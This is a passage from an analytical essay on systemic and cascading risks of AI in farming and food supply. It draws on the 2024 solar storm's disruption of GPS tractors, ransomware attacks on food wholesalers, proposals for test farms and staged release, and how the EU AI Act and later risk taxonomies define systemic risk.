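There is little sign that the losses spread beyond farms. American corn yields reached a record 179.3 bushels an acre in 2024, according to USDA (2025). Total production fell by 3%, but farmers had harvested 4% less land. Iowa, which has the most affected farms in Griffin's tables, also had a record yield (USDA's *Iowa Ag News*, 2025). Yields might have been higher without the storm, but even the largest estimated loss, 424 million bushels, is under 3% of the national harvest of 14.9 billion. The smallest estimate is about 0.1%.

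So the storm is good evidence that a shared dependency can disrupt many farms on the same afternoon, but it is poor evidence of a cascade. It does fit part of Perrow's account. Forecasters had warned airlines and electricity companies but, according to MPR News, did not know how much the storm would affect farmers. Many farmers thought their own machines had broken until they talked to friends.

Differences in equipment limited the damage. Farm Progress reports that farmers with mechanical row markers, which scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow, had no trouble. John Deere says in *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* that its older receivers were affected most, while its newest ones coped by tracking about 40 satellites and discarding bad signals. Deere has a commercial interest in promoting its newer receivers, but the explanation is plausible. It also means that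 GPS was not quite a single point of failure, even for farmers who all relied on it.

In November 2025, when few American farmers plant corn, another storm put GPS positions off by as much as 33 feet across the United States (Starr, 2026, *GPS Glitched Across The US by as Much as 33 Feet*). Griffin and colleagues suggest that cameras and deep learning could eventually guide tractors without satellites. AI could therefore remove the dependence on satellites, but if most tractors used the same vision model, they would depend on that model instead.

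### Attacks on food companies

Tzachor and colleagues point to two ransomware attacks in 2021, in which criminals locked companies' computer systems and demanded money. One hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and disrupted plants in Australia and North America. JBS restarted most of them within days and paid $11 million. The other hit NEW Cooperative, an American farm business that supplies feed grain for 11 million animals. The attackers demanded $5.9 million. Animals need feeding every day, so a feed supplier has far less time to recover than a seed company in winter.

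A later attack, on the wholesaler United Natural Foods, gives a better measure of the effect on supply. The company found intruders in its systems on 5 June 2025 and shut the systems down completely. It supplies 30,000 grocery stores across North America, according to Distribution Strategy's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). Many stores ran short of certain items, and Fortune (2025) shows empty shelves at a Whole Foods in New York. CyberScoop (2025) reports that the company was back to normal capacity within three weeks.

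SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack* (2025) reports that the company expected the attack to reduce sales by $350 million to $400 million and net income by $50 million to $60 million, with insurance covering most of the loss. The company has annual sales of almost $32 billion, so it would normally sell about $1.8 billion of goods in three weeks. If all the lost sales fell in that period, it lost roughly a fifth of its usual sales for those weeks. The loss was only a little over 1% of annual sales, and Insurance Journal's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400 Million Sales Hit* (2025) says that the company slightly raised its annual sales forecast because earlier sales had been strong.

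Lost sales don't measure lost food, because some shops will have bought from another wholesaler, and some customers will have bought a different brand or gone to a different shop. Fortune also describes empty shelves at some branches of the British grocer Co-op after an attack that spring, but gives no figure for the food that failed to arrive.

These cases come closer to a cascade than the solar storm does, because shops that nobody had attacked ran out of goods. They also suggest that the food system is least able to absorb delays after food leaves the farm. A corn farmer who loses four hours has the rest of the season to make up some of the loss, but a shop that depends on frequent deliveries can have gaps on its shelves within days. None of the attacks depended on the victim using AI. If AI made farms as dependent on continuous data as wholesalers already are, similar attacks could also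 stop work in the field, and a farm that missed its planting dates could not catch up in three weeks.

### Test farms, staged release and moratoria

Tzachor and colleagues propose that developers first try new systems in "digital sandboxes", supervised test farms where a mistake can do little harm. Friendly hackers could look for weaknesses, and developers would share anonymous reports of what went wrong so others could learn from it. The idea resembles the biosafety rules for testing genetically modified organisms. Existing examples are the Hands Free Hectare at Harper Adams University in England, where researchers test autonomous farm machines, and the AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda, which works on predicting the spread of plant diseases.

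A test farm should catch a sprayer that regularly applies too much, but rare faults are harder to catch. If an error has a 1% chance of occurring each year, testing on one farm for five years gives only about a 5% chance of seeing it. Testing on 100 farms for one year gives a 63% chance if the errors are independent, but only a 1% chance if they all depend on the same unusual weather. To catch such rare faults, the testers would have to create the unusual conditions themselves, for example by cutting off the satellite signal or feeding the model false sensor readings. Even then, a few test farms can't show how thousands of machines will affect a market or a power grid.

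Staged release reduces some of these risks by limiting how many farms a new fault can reach. Tzachor and colleagues propose moving products from sandboxes to progressively more regulated places before general use, and suggest that governments set aside public farmland for the early stages. In the example of 1,000 farms sharing one model, trying each new version on 50 farms first would reduce the damage from a fault that shows up quickly by 95%.

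Staged release could be slow in farming. A fault in fertiliser advice may take a whole season to show, so three stages could take three years, while a company may want to update its model every month. Developers could save time by testing in the southern hemisphere during the northern winter, but this risks bringing back transfer context bias. Staged release also would not prevent failures from dormant faults in equipment already in wide use, such as the receivers that failed in May 2024 after working for years.

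Tzachor and colleagues want governments to be able to impose moratoria on the most dangerous uses, so that institutions have time to assess the risks. These include technologies that could cause overharvesting, excessive fertilisation or damage to soil microbes over large areas. They set no threshold for how likely or widespread the harm would have to be. A regulator would also need to know how much land depended on the same model, and it couldn't learn this from a test on one farm or from existing surveys of AI use.

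## Whether lists of AI risks leave these dangers out

Regulators are more likely to ask how much land depends on one model if that danger is on a list of things to check. Galaz and colleagues argue that AI ethics principles mostly leave it out. In these statements, companies, governments and professional bodies promise to make AI fair, transparent, safe and so on. More than 200 sets of principles existed by the time the discussion paper came out.

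Some of the researchers who made this complaint worked on catastrophic risks from AI themselves, and they were not objecting to that research. Seth Baum's summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute presents the 2021 article as part of the institute's work on comparing and prioritising such risks. Three of the five researchers who wrote the 2022 agriculture paper, including Tzachor, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

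### The count of 186 documents

Galaz and colleagues tested their claim by counting words in documents on AI governance. They started with 255 documents from a database kept by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. They dropped 73 that were unavailable or irrelevant and added four they thought the database should have included, among them Google's AI principles and the ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group. In the resulting 186 documents, words about climate change, biodiversity, farming, forests, oceans and environmental sustainability were far rarer than words about transparency, accountability and bias.

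A word count measures emphasis only for the words searched. Galaz and colleagues did not search for "resilience", "cascading", "supply chain" or "systemic risk", so their result can show that the documents rarely mention nature, but not that they leave out failures that spread. The count also treats every mention alike. Some of the 186 documents are national AI strategies, where a promise of bigger harvests for farmers adds to the total for farming without identifying any risk. The neglect of environmental risk could therefore be worse than the count suggests.

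However, documents about AI are likely to mention farming less often than transparency, because transparency matters for nearly every use of AI and farming is only one industry. Counting words about hospitals or banks as well would have shown whether the documents covered farming less than other industries or had little about any industry.

General principles can also apply to farming without mentioning it, and Galaz and colleagues accept that many of the principles on bias and transparency apply to some of the problems they describe. A duty to test for bias would cover a model that gives worse advice to small farms, but not one that gives every farm excellent advice on this year's yield while the soil gets worse.

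### Standards, regulation and adaptive governance

Galaz and colleagues make a similar complaint about technical standards and regulation, this time without new data. Standards bodies had begun to turn ethical principles into procedures that companies could follow. Examples include a 2020 report on trustworthy AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a British standard on the ethical design of robots. Galaz and colleagues think these efforts deal mostly with known risks inside one organisation, such as whether a company can explain its model's decisions. They also want the standards from ISO's committees for farm machinery and environmental management to cover AI risks.

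Galaz and colleagues argue that proposed regulations mostly protect individuals from faulty products. An inspector of a robot sprayer, for example, can check that it stops when someone walks in front of it, but has no reason to ask what would happen if 50,000 sprayers received the same faulty update in the same week. Environmental regulators cannot reliably fill this gap either, because in many places they lack the power or staff to enforce existing rules.

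Galaz and colleagues propose adaptive governance, in which authorities keep revising the rules as the technology and the ecosystems change. They want it to combine government regulation with rules that industry sets for itself. They don't say who would revise the rules or what evidence would prompt a revision. A government could, for example, at first only ask companies to report how much land is managed with advice from their models, and then require extra testing of any model used on more than a tenth of the country's cropland.

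Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators of complex systems must be ready to act early, on incomplete information, because by the time the harm is clear it may be too late to contain. They also point out that existing frameworks allow for revision without specifying what should trigger it. For instance, it is unclear what the European Union would need to learn before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency.

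Flexible rules are also easy to remove. The October 2023 US executive order on AI gave government agencies a lot of discretion, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A tractor maker might reasonably wait to see if such a rule lasts before paying for a backup steering system.

### Two definitions of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, three years after the article, uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Galaz and colleagues look at how harm spreads, while the Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

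Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, break the Act's definition into three conditions. The risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Suppose 100,000 farms in a region use a small model that only recommends fertiliser doses. A faulty update makes it recommend too little, harvests fall, and mills run short of grain. The next year, farmers overcompensate and the surplus fertiliser runs into lakes. This is a systemic risk in Galaz and colleagues' sense, because the failure spreads from a machine to people and then to an ecosystem.

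This is not a systemic risk under the Act, even though the harm may well be significant, because the model is not general-purpose and is far from the frontier. If it has 10 million adjustable parameters and learned from a billion measurements, its training took about 6 × 10¹⁶ calculations by a common rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter per measurement), or roughly one 170-millionth of the threshold.

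The result might be the same even if the farmers had used a chatbot built on one of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that the most likely reading of the Act requires a risk to be much greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. Bad fertiliser advice probably fails that test because, according to evidence they cite, false answers become rarer as models improve. The Act's definition could, however, cover a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon, even if the harm never spread beyond the people the weapon hit. The discussion paper's definition would not cover that case.

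Kolt and colleagues say that the Act's approach "largely ignores" the unpredictable and cascading nature of risk in connected systems. This seems too harsh. They quote part of the definition but stop just before the words about spreading along the value chain. Recital 110, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, also mentions disruption of critical sectors and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. But the value chain is only one route by which harm can spread. It would include a flaw that passes from a model into a hundred farming apps, but not obviously a failed harvest that closes a mill.

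A law that used Galaz and colleagues' broad definition would be hard to enforce and could burden very small firms, because almost any software in a supply chain could cause problems for others. Hacker and colleagues suggest defining systemic risk broadly and then specifying separately which models must meet the extra duties. Under this approach, legislators could still exempt the fertiliser model to save costs or concentrate enforcement, without implying that small models are harmless.

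### What later lists include

The best test of whether the gap has closed is a review by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three academic databases, found 1,781 documents and narrowed them down to 86. From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk, one of which is the environment, and 50 sources of risk. Most of the dangers in the 2021 discussion paper have a counterpart somewhere in the two lists:

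| Danger in the discussion paper | Nearest entries in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Biased models and allocative harms | Discrimination; incomplete or biased training data |
| Unequal access and benefits | Economy; dependency on providers |
| Cascading failures | Network interconnectivity; centralised platforms; algorithmic monoculture |
| Cyberattacks | Security |
| Misinformation | Information |
| Efficiency at the expense of resilience | No close match |

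The charge of neglect no longer holds for academic lists in general, but it still holds for the danger most closely tied to ecology, which is what happens to a landscape when software manages it for yield. The environment category doesn't fill that gap. Uuk and colleagues describe it as AI's impact on the environment, including climate change and pollution, but the only source of risk they explicitly connect to it is AI's energy use. Hacker and colleagues also argue for treating environmental harm as systemic mainly because of energy and water use, whereas the 2021 discussion paper set AI's own footprint aside.

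The taxonomy is also weak evidence that other researchers reached the same conclusions independently, because the 2021 article and Tzachor's paper are both among the 86 documents. Uuk and colleagues quote Tzachor's paper when they describe the danger of centralised platforms. No other title among the 86 mentions agriculture or sustainability. That may be partly because the search used phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact" alongside "artificial intelligence". It would have missed an agronomist's paper on machine learning and crop failure that didn't use those phrases.

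Uuk and colleagues call their work a first version based on a rapid review, and they do not judge whether the risks are plausible. A risk's inclusion in the taxonomy shows only that someone has raised it in the academic literature.

Official lists that companies must act on, or have agreed to act on, are narrower. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, the code lists environmental harm among the types of risk that developers should consider. It also includes compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk systemic, and both would apply to a regime shift. But the code specifies only four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hacker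 and colleagues doubt that developers will give much attention to anything else.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has also narrowed. The January 2025 edition had sections on environmental risks and on single points of failure. The 2026 edition's section on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

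The code's four risks are roughly the ones that people who study catastrophic risk worry about most. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a distinction that can be used to connect these risks to harms that seem minor beside them, such as a failed harvest. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, also coauthored the taxonomy and the paper with Hacker. An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity could never recover.

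On what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view, an AI catastrophe happens suddenly, for example when a superintelligent AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure devices have already weakened institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to respond together.

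This story covers economies, politics and armed forces but not farms, which would be easy to add. Galaz and colleagues also worry about a slow loss of resilience followed by a shock, and a society short of food would probably cope worse with a blackout.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more connected. In Kasirzadeh's example, a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is poor evidence for an irreversible collapse, because the world recovered. Connections also help recovery, since trade can make up for a failed harvest.

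Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they find. An agriculture ministry that recorded which models farms depend on could be one such body. Monitoring of this kind is close to what Galaz and colleagues want from adaptive governance, and it would be useful even if the existential part of the argument were wrong.

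### Ranking risks by severity

Someone who wrote a short list of AI risks could defend leaving farms off it by arguing that regulators have limited time and should spend it on the worst dangers. In an invented example, one risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people, and a crop failure has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 10,000. The crop failure is 100 times as likely, but its expected deaths are 1,000 a year, compared with 100,000 for the other risk.

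The real cases so far support ranking farm risks low, since neither the 2024 solar storm nor the attack on United Natural Foods did lasting damage to the food supply.

But ranking risks by severity doesn't show where effort will do the most good. If spending a million dollars on manual switches and backup systems halved the danger of the crop failure, it would save an average of 500 lives a year. If the same money reduced the larger risk by only 0.1%, it would save 100. It makes sense to put weapons and loss of control at the top of a list because they are more severe, but the list should still include cheap precautions against smaller dangers.

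The ranking also depends on the risks being separate. If Kasirzadeh is right, a run of bad harvests could make a later catastrophe more likely or harder to survive, and the deaths from the harvests alone would understate the harm. Nobody has measured how large that effect would be. Uuk and colleagues avoid ranking their categories by listing them alphabetically, on the grounds that their relative importance may change with time and place.

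### Later work on AI and the environment

In 2025, Galaz and other researchers proposed an "Earth alignment" principle in *Nature Sustainability*, under which developers would steer AI towards keeping the planet's climate and ecosystems stable. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means making an AI system do what people intend. The new principle adds an environmental aim because a system that does exactly what a farmer asks may still damage the land.

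Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues published a longer report, *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, in November 2025. It looks mainly at how AI could help scientists study problems such as water shortages and biodiversity loss. Its chapter on risks repeats the three biases from 2021, in places almost word for word. The chapter also adds chatbots' false answers and AI's environmental footprint, including electricity, cooling water and discarded hardware that can leak lead and mercury.

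The report also has new evidence on gaps in the data. Its authors counted 2,548 mentions of the United States and 2,286 of China, including researchers' affiliations, in more than 8,500 studies of AI and sustainability. Niger and Tuvalu had none, although Niger's population may double in 30 years and rising seas threaten Tuvalu. The counts fit the 2021 argument that models learn least about the places with the most to lose, but they measure where researchers work and what they study, not how well any model performs.

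The risk chapter, whose list of AI risks Galaz helped write, has no section on cascading failures or on the trade-off between efficiency and resilience, which were the most distinctive parts of the 2021 argument. This need not mean that Galaz has changed position, because the authors say their list is not exhaustive and the chapter is aimed at scientists who use AI for research. Google DeepMind paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and design, and two of the authors work there. The report declares all this, and nothing in it suggests that the funding affected the choice of risks.

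The German Informatics Society has taken up the systemic part of the argument. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) define these risks as harms that come mainly from AI's integration into economies and infrastructure, rather than from its direct use of resources, and that spread through feedback. They trace how conditions such as concentrated power and weak regulation lead to mechanisms such as rebound effects, in which people use a process more because it has become more efficient. Cheaper irrigation, for example, might encourage farmers to water more land. Schön and colleagues also go further on policy than the 2021 article by calling for mandatory systemic risk assessments before companies release models or deploy them on a large scale.

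Schön and colleagues are a separate team with public funding, and their agreement carries some weight, but their assessment adds little new evidence. It reviews existing literature and cites both the 2021 article and the taxonomy, which itself drew on the article. The team also interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies, but describes the interviews as illustrations, "not intended as primary empirical evidence". One case study is on agriculture and biodiversity, so the new material on farming consists of interviews with two people.
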